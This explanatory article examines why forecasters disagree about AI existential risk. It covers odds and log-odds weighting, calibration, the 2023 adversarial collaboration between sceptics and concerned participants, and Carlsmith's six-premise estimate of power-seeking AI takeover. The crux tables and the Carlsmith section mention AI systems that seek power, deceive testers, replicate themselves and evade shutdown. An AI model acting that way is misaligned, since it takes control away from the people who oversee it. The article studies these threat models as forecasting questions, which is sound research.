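# Why forecasters who share the same considerations still disagree about AI risk: how estimates are combined

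## From a list of considerations to a probability

A forecast of AI risk is the probability someone assigns to a harmful outcome of artificial intelligence, such as human extinction before 2100. Insurers can price fire cover by counting past fires, but AI has never caused human extinction, so forecasters rely on considerations, which are facts and arguments that bear on how likely the outcome is. For example, AI systems have become more capable very quickly, and developers have only imperfect methods for controlling them. But most catastrophes predicted in the past never happened, and governments can step in. Forecasters have no agreed procedure for turning a list like this into a single probability.

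The resulting probabilities differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which the median sceptic ended at 0.12% and the median worried participant at 20% for the same catastrophe.

### Considerations, weights and rules

Two forecasters may disagree because they know different considerations. One may have read about an experiment that the other missed, and a conversation can fix that. They may also know the same considerations but give them different weights, meaning that the same consideration moves one forecaster's probability further than the other's. Or they may agree on the considerations and their weights but combine them differently. For example, one may multiply the probabilities of a series of steps, while the other averages the estimates from several models.

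Missing facts seem to explain only a modest part of the public argument. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract chains of premises from interviews on Lex Fridman's technology podcast, then compared those with optimistic conclusions about existential risk to those with pessimistic ones. Across roughly 7,500 clashing pairs, 40.1% of the root differences concerned cause and effect and 25.7% concerned forecasts. Current facts accounted for only 19.0%, although they made up 38.6% of the premises. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree on the present state of the technology, and both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether anyone could recover from a failure.

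The method detects only incompatible claims, so it misses differences in how much weight speakers give to an argument they both accept. If one speaker accepts the argument wholeheartedly and the other with little conviction, the method registers no difference between them.

Such differences are puzzling in theory. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* recounts Robert Aumann's proof that rational agents cannot disagree if they start from the same prior probabilities (the ones they hold before seeing the evidence) and their final probabilities are common knowledge among them. The theorem rarely applies in practice, largely because people start from different priors. Someone who begins from the rarity of past extinctions and someone who begins from what happened to other species when humans arrived will hold different probabilities before they consider any argument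 about AI.

### Probabilities, odds and log-odds

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. Someone with a credence of 75% in rain tomorrow thinks rain is three times as likely as no rain.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming that another is true. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert answered 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and 10% if it is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. To get an overall probability, a forecaster multiplies each conditional probability by the chance of its condition and adds the results. If slow and rapid progress were the only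 possibilities, a forecaster who accepted both numbers and thought the two equally likely would arrive at 6%. With a one-in-five chance of rapid progress, the result would be 3.6%.

Odds express a probability as a ratio of the chance for to the chance against, p/(1−p). A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Odds are convenient because evidence multiplies them. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability,

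new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A test result that is four times as likely when a patient is ill as when she is healthy multiplies the odds of illness by 4.

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so a probability of 10% becomes ln(1/9), or about −2.2. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the contributions of independent pieces of evidence can be added.

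| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.39 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 64% | 16 to 9 | +0.58 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | +2.20 |

A probability of 20% is about 20 percentage points higher than one of 0.1%, but its odds are 250 times as high. Evidence strong enough to move one forecaster from 0.1% to 20% would move another from 20% to 98%.

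### One argument, two weights

Suppose two people both put the risk at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Both read the same theoretical argument that advanced AI would be hard to control, and both accept it. The first multiplies her odds by 16 in response, which gives odds of 16 to 9, a probability of 16/25, or 64%.

The second finds nothing wrong with the argument either, but he has seen many plausible arguments about the future fail, and he gives it half the weight. On the log-odds scale a factor of 16 is worth 2.77, and half of that is 1.39, which corresponds to a factor of 4 (the square root of 16, not half of it). His odds go to 4 to 9, which is 4/13, or 31%. In symbols, with w for the weight,

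new log-odds = old log-odds + w × ln(likelihood ratio).

With w = 1 the sum is −2.20 + 2.77 = 0.58, after rounding. With w = 0.5 it is −2.20 + 1.39 = −0.81.

The effect grows with the number of arguments. Suppose both people had started at 0.1% and accepted two independent arguments of this strength. At full weight, the arguments multiply the odds by 16 × 16 = 256, which raises the risk to 20%. At half weight, they multiply the odds by 4 × 4 = 16, which raises it to 1.6%.

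Economists have measured weights like these in the laboratory, mostly with a model that David Grether published in 1980. It puts one weight on the prior and another on the evidence, and both equal 1 for a person who follows Bayes' rule. Chan, Charness and colleagues (2024), in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, showed subjects a grid of 100 black and white squares, in which each white square stood for a successful project. The computer picked one square at random, and a test that was right either 60% or 80% of the time reported its color. With 20 white squares and a positive result from the 80% test, the odds start at 1 to 4, the test multiplies them by 4, and the correct answer is 50%. Subjects saw some grids for a quarter of a second and others for up to 30 seconds. After the longer look, they put more weight on the prior and less on the test. In theory, being surer of the prior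 should not have changed their average answer as long as the average prior stayed the same.

Other experiments find quite different weights. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) estimates 0.68 for the prior and 2.20 for the evidence. That is a strong overreaction to evidence, since a signal that should multiply the odds by 4 would instead multiply them by about 21. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), people overreacted to signals that were right less than about 64% of the time (a factor of 1.8 or less) and underreacted to stronger ones. So there is no standard human weight to correct for.

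In the laboratory, the experimenter knows the right factor, so a weight of 0.5 is a mistake. Nobody knows the right factor for an argument about AI. To justify a factor of 16, someone would have to judge how much more often people come up with convincing arguments of this kind for true conclusions than for false ones. The man at 31% may be underreacting, or he may have a better sense of how often such arguments fail. An observer can't tell which from his estimate, or even whether he gives half weight to a factor of 16 or full weight to a factor of 4, because both give 31%.

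The rule a forecaster uses to combine estimates can matter as much as the weight she gives each one. For example, she might give equal weight to an estimate of 0.1% from historical precedent and one of 20% from the arguments. She would then report 10% if she averaged the probabilities, but 1.6% if she averaged the log-odds.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as her probabilities imply, so that about seven of every ten events she puts at 70% occur. The Brier score measures the accuracy of each forecast. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

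Good forecasters do far better than that. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports a score of 0.0225 for ten forecasters hired by the forecasting site Metaculus, the same score a person would get by missing by 15 percentage points every time. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives 0.081 for superforecasters, who are generalists selected by researchers for their accuracy in past tournaments. The two groups answered different questions, and some questions are harder than others, so the gap does not show that the superforecasters are worse.

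Neither measure can settle who is right about AI risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the arrival of human-level AI is a one-time event that has not resolved, and that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to long, fuzzy ones. Even reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would be weak evidence about who was right. Someone who put the risk at 0.1% would have given that outcome a probability of 99.9%, and someone who put it at 20% would have given it 80%, so the result would favour the first person by a factor of only 1.25.

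### Combining in one head and combining across people

In the methods described so far, a single forecaster combines steps, routes to disaster, models or arguments into one probability. Pooling instead merges the finished probabilities of several people, for instance by taking their median.

People often confuse combining one forecaster's models with pooling several forecasters' estimates, which can produce the wrong number. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps. Ann gives the first step a 90% chance and the second, if the first has happened, 10%. Ben gives them 10% and 90%. Both put the catastrophe at 9%, so any sensible pooling of their answers gives 9%. But an analyst who averages their views on each step gets 50% and 50%, then multiplies them to get 25%, almost three times what either of them believes. The reasons for combining also differ, because Ben may know something that Ann does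 not, whereas two models in Ann's head draw on the same knowledge.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separate disagreement about AI progress from disagreement about its effects. They asked economists and other groups how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress was, and what would happen to the economy in each case. About 84% of the variation in the economists' forecasts of US growth in 2030 came from uncertainty within individual forecasters, who each thought a wide range of outcomes possible. The other 16% came from differences between forecasters, nearly all of them about how AI would affect growth at a given level of progress. Differences over the pace of progress contributed 0.3%. Some of the apparent disagreement about effects may actually be about progress, since two economists can interpret "rapid progress" differently, though Karger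 and colleagues think this effect is small. The shares could be quite different for forecasts of extinction, so the study is useful mainly for its design, which shows where forecasters disagree by asking about the condition and the consequence separately.

### Who makes the estimates, and of what

Domain experts, who study AI or its dangers, are one of three groups whose estimates of AI risk are used. They know the considerations best, but few have a record of tested forecasts, and those who answer surveys about risk may be more worried than those who don't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's 2015 analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, says that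 its probabilities may be less well calibrated than those of practised forecasters, and that experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

Superforecasters, by contrast, have a tested record on questions that resolve within months or a few years, but no special knowledge of AI. Nobody has an empirical basis for deciding which kind of expertise should count for more. The Forecasting Research Institute put both groups into one tournament in 2022, and its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found them about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. But 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that the experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

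Individual writers, including philosophers, AI researchers and bloggers, also publish long arguments that end with a probability. They choose their own definitions and tend to show more of their arithmetic than survey respondents do, which makes their reasoning easier to analyze.

Estimates of "AI risk" may also refer to different outcomes. In the 2022 tournament, extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. A catastrophe usually means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which could leave most people alive. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Because people could survive such a loss, a forecaster may think an existential catastrophe is much more likely than extinction alone.

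Experts don't always give higher probabilities than superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of both groups. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. A few weeks later, superforecasters gave a 70% probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, while experts gave 62%.

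## Evidence that AI forecasters weigh the same arguments differently

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which gave experts and superforecasters four months to change each other's minds about threats to humanity. The 169 forecasters went through four stages of deliberation, according to an account Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

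Some participants thought there was little arguing in the tournament. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes one of them, Damien Laird, who saw comments and chat messages dwindle as the tournament went on. Another, Peter McCluskey, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and admitted that he had been "unprepared to explain why I thought AI was underhyped in 2022". If they are right, the tournament is poor evidence about how people weigh arguments, because many participants may never have heard the arguments properly.

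### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Partly to test such complaints, the institute ran a second project in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. A peer-reviewed version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. The eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. In this project, an existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years.

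The sceptics read about the case for AI risk, and most of them questioned specialists from DeepMind, the British research agency ARIA and Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. Each pair had to summarise each other's views, then look for questions that might settle their disagreement. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

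| Risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the two groups' medians narrowed by about a fifth in percentage points but only 8% in log-odds, and the discussion itself probably caused little of this. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them cited the reaction of policymakers and the public to AI risk, which was growing quickly in the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Only one mentioned something that sounds like an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Five sceptics raised their estimates (not counting a sixth who was correcting a typing error), four lowered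 theirs, and the sceptics' mean fell.

Scholars in other adversarial collaborations have been somewhat more flexible. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. But scholars can run new studies together, while no one can run an experiment on whether AI will cause extinction by 2100.

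### Whether the groups understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap, starting with the possibility that the groups had misunderstood each other. After the project, they surveyed both groups on the three best arguments for each side, and the answers were similar. Both groups said the sceptics' best arguments were that extinction requires many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. They said the concerned group's best arguments were that AI progress is fast, that nobody knows how to solve alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), and that AI systems with very different goals might all seek resources and resist being shut down.

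When the sceptics summarised the concerned group's case, they left out the first argument on that group's own list, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary. The argument was that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. It concerns how to combine the other considerations, so the sceptics may have understood all of those without seeing why the concerned group arrived at 20%. However, Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one survey answer that makes this argument, so the concerned participants may not have pressed it very hard.

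### Questions that resolve by 2030

If the groups disagreed only because they expected different things of the next few years, their estimates should have converged once they all imagined the same near-term events. Participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate. The organisers asked participants to spend ten minutes each on 33 of them and about an hour each on four. For each question, participants gave the probability of the event and the risk of existential catastrophe if it happened. The groups started at roughly 25% and 0.10%, and their medians for five of the questions were as follows.

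| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
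| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.10% |

Both groups gave a theoretical solution to alignment a 5% chance, but such a solution would have divided the concerned group's median odds of catastrophe by 16 and left the sceptics' odds unchanged. A finding that AI could replicate itself and evade shutdown would have multiplied the sceptics' odds by 10, while the concerned median would have stayed at 25%.

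These numbers are the project's most direct evidence that the groups weigh the same considerations differently, but they don't isolate a difference in weights. A sceptic who thinks AI could not kill everyone by 2100, whatever its goals, is right to ignore a solution to alignment. Some concerned participants found the idea of a successful evaluation reassuring because people would have caught the danger in time, and their reassurance offset the alarm of others.

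Participants could disagree even about whether an event should raise or lower their estimates of the risk. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, ten of the 22 would have raised their estimates, eight would have lowered them and four would have left them unchanged. The concerned group itself split six to five. Some participants thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others took it as a sign of dangerous AI to come.

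The question about replication and shutdown did the most to bring the groups together. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael. Blake put the risk at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. Blake gave evaluators a 15% chance of finding those abilities, and Yael gave them 31.5%. If they do find them, Blake would barely move and Yael would go up to 30.5%, which widens the gap to about 30.3 points. If they don't, Yael would go down to 19.4%, which narrows it to 19.2. Blending the two participants' chances gives 22.2%, so the expected gap is

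0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points,

about one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, and put the reduction at 5.35%.

Yael doesn't expect to become less worried on average, since 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 = 22.9, which is where she started. No consistent forecaster does, because someone who expects to be less worried later should already be less worried now. The expected gap shrinks only because the calculation uses a lower chance of bad news than Yael does. So a crux can close a large gap only if the two sides disagree sharply about whether the event will happen and mostly agree about what it would mean. For the typical pair, no question came close to meeting both conditions. But the organisers did not ask about combinations of events, and several cruxes together might have closed more of the gap.

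Among the questions resolving by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and alignment researchers for the concerned participants. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because people whose reasoning you trust have probably learned something if they change their minds. But the median sceptic would have learned nothing from alignment researchers changing their minds, and finding out whether they had would, in expectation, have widened the typical pair's disagreement by about 10%.

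### Longer horizons and milder disasters

The groups agreed more about the distant future. The median probability that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people and that robotics would lag behind, and they thought society might decide against using powerful AI widely.

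The organisers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes, including extinction, AI halving the human population, and AI pushing average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When a bad outcome from AI occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns do not add up.)

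At the end of the project, the concerned group's median odds of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were about 200 times the sceptics'. For the broader set of outcomes, their median odds were 6.5 times as high by 2100 and 1.6 times as high over a thousand years. On the odds scale, the gap narrows mostly because the broader set includes milder disasters, and less because of the longer horizon.

The sceptics' doubt that AI could kill the last survivors explains only part of the gap. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics' median was still 1%, compared with 32% for the other group.

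### Trust in arguments with many steps

Rosenberg and colleagues' remaining explanation is that the groups had different ideas about what counts as good evidence. The sceptics doubted that anyone could forecast the future with a theoretical argument of many steps. They thought the world is too complicated for such arguments and usually changes slowly. The concerned participants trusted these arguments more and precedents less, because they expected AI to change the world too radically for past rates to be much help. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone, while the concerned participants thought it was that humanity would go on living alongside something smarter than itself.

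According to Teshi, a concerned participant, sceptics tend to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, which produces a low risk. Concerned participants list the things that must go right for humanity to survive and multiply those probabilities, which produces a low chance of survival. Teshi called the first style "default-success" and the second "default-failure".

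Agreeing on the considerations may do little to bring estimates closer together, as a call between Blake and a concerned participant named Wesley shows. Blake said that current safeguards did not seem sufficient and that people might not invent better ones in time. Wesley agreed that people probably would not, and that humanity might turn out not to need better safeguards, but added, "I just don't get one-in-a-thousand out of that." The moderator suggested that Blake was reserving most of the probability for possibilities nobody had thought of, and Blake said this might be fair. Wesley asked why nearly all of those possibilities should leave humans alive.

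This explanation seems plausible to me as a reading of the transcripts, but the evidence for it is softer than the forecasts.

Rosenberg and colleagues drew it from comments, calls and survey answers, and did not measure how much anyone discounts an argument for each extra step. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the concerned participants might trust long arguments only when the subject is AI, which could be special pleading. Another thought the difference might come from the positions themselves, because someone who predicts a break with the past needs several steps to explain why it will happen, while someone who expects continuity can point to the historical record.

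The podcast study by Koçak and colleagues suggests that some of the disagreement lies in the premises. It traces the dispute over existential risk to beliefs about design and emergence in complex systems, roughly whether a system behaves as its makers intend or develops behaviour that nobody planned. It finds no significant disagreement about moral values. A person who expects unplanned behaviour will find many steps in the case for AI risk more probable, even if they trust long arguments no more than others do. But the method cannot detect differences in how people weigh arguments, so it could hardly have traced the dispute to them.

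### Laboratory disputes over the same cues

In the 1960s and 1970s, the psychologists Kenneth Hammond in the United States and Berndt Brehmer in Sweden deliberately created disagreements of this kind. They were studying what they called cognitive conflict, in which people disagree because they use the same information differently, even though their interests don't clash. They trained two people separately to make a judgment from the same cues. The task might be to judge how democratic a country's institutions were from the freedom of its elections and the extent of state control. One person's training made elections a good guide, and the other's favoured state control.

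The experimenters then brought the two people together to judge new cases that required both cues. Each person made a private judgment, the pair discussed the case and agreed on a joint answer, and then they learned the correct one. After many cases, the experimenters could use regression to estimate how much weight each person gave each cue and how consistently they applied those weights.

The weights converged, but the private judgments went on differing almost as much as before. People gave up their old weights faster than they mastered new ones, so their judgments became erratic, and inconsistency replaced the difference in weights as the source of disagreement. If the erratic parts of the two people's judgments are unrelated, then

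correlation between their judgments = G × R₁ × R₂,

where G is the correlation their judgments would have if both applied their weights perfectly, and R₁ and R₂ measure how consistently each person does so. Suppose that G starts at 0.6 and both people are perfectly consistent, so their judgments correlate at 0.6. If their weights then become identical, G rises to 1. But if each person's consistency falls to 0.8, the correlation is 1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, hardly better than before.

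The concerned participants of 2023 were inconsistent too. In their ten-minute forecasts, the median participant would have put the risk at 37% after two AI disasters of increasing size. When they spent about an hour on the question, the median was 17%, lower than where they had started. Still, inconsistency can't explain the gap between the groups. Random errors would mostly cancel out in the medians, and errors large enough to matter would have put some sceptics above some concerned participants. But the most worried sceptic ended at 2%, below the least worried concerned participant at 2.4%.

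Unlike forecasters of extinction, the laboratory pairs also learned the right answer after every case, which gave them a reason to adjust their weights.

### Other explanations for the gap

Different starting assumptions could produce the same estimates as different weights. Suppose again that the arguments for AI risk, at full weight, multiply the odds by 256, which takes a concerned participant from 0.1% to 20%. A sceptic who also starts at 0.1% ends at 0.12% if she gives the arguments about 3% of their full weight. She also ends at 0.12% if she gives them full weight but starts at about 1 in 210,000. Rosenberg and colleagues have no estimates from before the participants had met the arguments, so they cannot tell these two cases apart.

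The groups may also expect different things to happen after 2030, which the short-term cruxes can't reveal. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They were especially far apart on the chance of AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100, at 12% and 0.02%. They were much closer on the chance of people using AI to cause it, at 0.5% and 0.03%. A general distrust of long arguments should lower estimates of both risks, since a plot to kill everyone with AI also has to succeed at many steps. So the extra disagreement about AI acting on its own probably reflects different beliefs about what goals AI systems will have.

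The selection of participants certainly made the gap larger. The organisers chose only people from the two ends of the range. They also picked the sceptics from people who had taken part in the 2022 tournament and still put the risk below 1%, which excluded anyone the arguments had already persuaded. With 22 participants chosen this way, the project can show that some thoughtful people still disagree widely after long discussion, but not how common such people are.

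Motivated reasoning is harder to assess. Rosenberg and colleagues mention it as a possibility but don't test it. A commenter on the institute's summary argued that the concerned participants had more reason to be biased, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. The superforecasters would have lost little by moving to 2% or 3%. The commenter granted that superforecasters could also be biased, and a reputation for resisting dramatic predictions might well be one source of bias.

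### Whether the same evidence permits two answers

The philosopher Roger White argues that a body of evidence supports only one rational attitude to a claim, a view known as uniqueness. On this view, if the two groups had exactly the same evidence, 0.12% and 20% could not both be rational. If a juror could rationally believe either that the defendant was guilty or that he was innocent on the same evidence, then weighing it would seem no better than taking a pill that produced one of the two beliefs at random.

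Permissivists think that the evidence sometimes leaves room for more than one rational answer. Thomas Kelly draws on William James's idea that people can differ in how much they care about believing truths and avoiding errors. A bold person may believe something on evidence that leaves a cautious person undecided. Miriam Schoenfield replies to the pill argument that people reason by different standards. Each person thinks her own standards are more likely than the alternatives to lead her to the truth, so from her point of view, following them is nothing like taking a random pill.

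Schoenfield's view fits the 2023 project rather well, since each group thought its own way of treating long arguments was more reliable. But even if the evidence permits a range of credences, that range may not include both 0.12% and 20%. If White is right, at least one group has made a mistake, but we can't tell which from his argument.

Aumann's theorem, which says that certain rational people cannot agree to disagree, may support White less than it seems to. The theorem requires identical priors and common knowledge of each other's final probabilities, and *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that it also requires common knowledge of each other's rationality. Common knowledge means that each person knows the fact, knows that the other knows it, knows that the other knows that she knows it, and so on without end.

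The theorem applies even if they have seen different evidence. For example, two doctors might both start at 50% that a patient is ill, and each run a separate test that is right 75% of the time. One gets a positive result and announces 75%, and the other gets a negative result and announces 25%. Each can then work out the other's result, and because the two results cancel out, both doctors return to 50%.

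This works only because each doctor trusts that the other started from the same prior and reasoned correctly. The participants in the 2023 project shared their estimates and reasons for weeks, but they had different priors and did not trust each other's reasoning in this way. One sceptic said that alignment researchers seemed to think very differently, so if they could not convince him now, he was not sure he should follow them if they later changed their minds.

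## Multiplying the steps to catastrophe

The usual name for multiplying the probabilities of everything that must go wrong, as Teshi thought sceptics do, is conjunctive decomposition. The forecaster estimates each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and the chain rule of probability justifies the multiplication. For three steps,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

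Ignoring the conditions can change the result a great deal. Suppose a flight leaves late on 30% of days, and a passenger misses her connection on 20% of days overall but on 60% of the days when the flight is late. The chance that the flight is late and she misses her connection is 0.30 × 0.60 = 18%. Multiplying the two overall figures would give 6%, because it treats the missed connection as independent of the delay.

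The chain rule is a theorem, so forecasters have no reason to argue about it, but they can choose different steps and assign them different probabilities. They can also get very different answers from the same probabilities, depending on how they handle uncertainty about each step.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used the chain rule to estimate the probability that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people. He worried that they would seek power because power helps with almost any goal.

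In 2021, he gave a 65% chance that these systems would become possible and affordable to build by 2070, based mostly on his own forecast of AI progress. A reader who now considers this premise certain but keeps the rest of his numbers would get a risk of 7.9% instead of his 5.1%.

Carlsmith thought it 80% likely that people would have strong incentives to build such systems if they could, since planning and understanding the wider world seem useful for many tasks. He assigned most of the remaining 20% to the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems could do the same work.

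He gave a 40% probability to his premise about alignment, which is that it will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. Developers select AI systems for good performance on measurable tests, without directly controlling or understanding the objectives that result. But he expected testing to catch many problems before deployment, and he thought that deceiving the testers was a fairly specific behaviour that developers would be looking out for.

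He then gave a 65% probability to deployed systems seeking power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage. Developers would have strong reasons to avoid mistakes of this size, and would probably see smaller failures first. But he expected less responsible developers to take the risk, which would pressure the others to follow.

A trillion dollars is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is a long way from the end of human control. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that the power-seeking would grow until nearly all of humanity had permanently lost power. Finally, he gave 95% to this being an existential catastrophe, by which he means an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. It might not be one if the AI systems that took over went on to create a good future. Altogether,

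0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%.

This is a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, because one could still happen if some of the six premises were false. For example, scientists might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. His estimate also leaves out catastrophes in which people use AI to do harm.

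He also tried a shorter chain of three premises, partly to guard against what the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, which means reaching a misleadingly low probability by multiplying badly judged probabilities for each step. He gave the three premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. He admitted that this was weak confirmation, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

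In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the premises. Small increases in the first five, from 65%, 80%, 40%, 65% and 40% to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, would be enough to bring the product to 10%.

### Where the superforecasters disagreed

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment, whose superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave their own probabilities for its premises. They first worked alone, then questioned each other's views on a shared platform, and made their last updates in May 2023. The table gives their median probability for each premise, given that the premises above it are true. Each running product is the chance that every premise up to that point is true.

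| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Running product | Superforecasters, 2023 | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.52% |
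| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.21% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith that people would build these systems and that safe versions would be much harder to build. They were less worried about trillion-dollar damage, which roughly offsets their earlier pessimism, so the two chains give similar answers up to that point, 14% and 10%.

Nearly all of the gap comes from the two steps that follow. Carlsmith's probability that such damage would grow into a permanent loss of human power was eight times the superforecasters', and his probability that this loss would be an existential catastrophe was 2.4 times theirs. These two differences multiply to a factor of 19, and the whole gap is a factor of about 25.

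The disagreement about whether losing power would be a catastrophe is at least partly about values. Two people could agree exactly on what AI systems would do after taking over and still disagree about how bad it would be. A good forecasting record therefore gives little reason to prefer the superforecasters' answer on this question. If they had accepted Carlsmith's 95% for this step, the product of their estimates would have been 0.50% instead of 0.21%.

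### Why medians do not multiply

The superforecasters also gave an overall probability that all six premises are true. Their median was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. Their overall estimate was therefore about a fifth of Carlsmith's, while the product was about a twenty-fifth of his.

Both figures can be correct. As before, Ann gives two steps 90% and 10%, and Ben gives them 10% and 90%, so each puts the catastrophe at 9%. A third forecaster, Cara, gives both steps 20% and so puts the catastrophe at 4%. The median for each step is 20%, and multiplying the medians gives 4%, but the median of the three overall answers is 9%.

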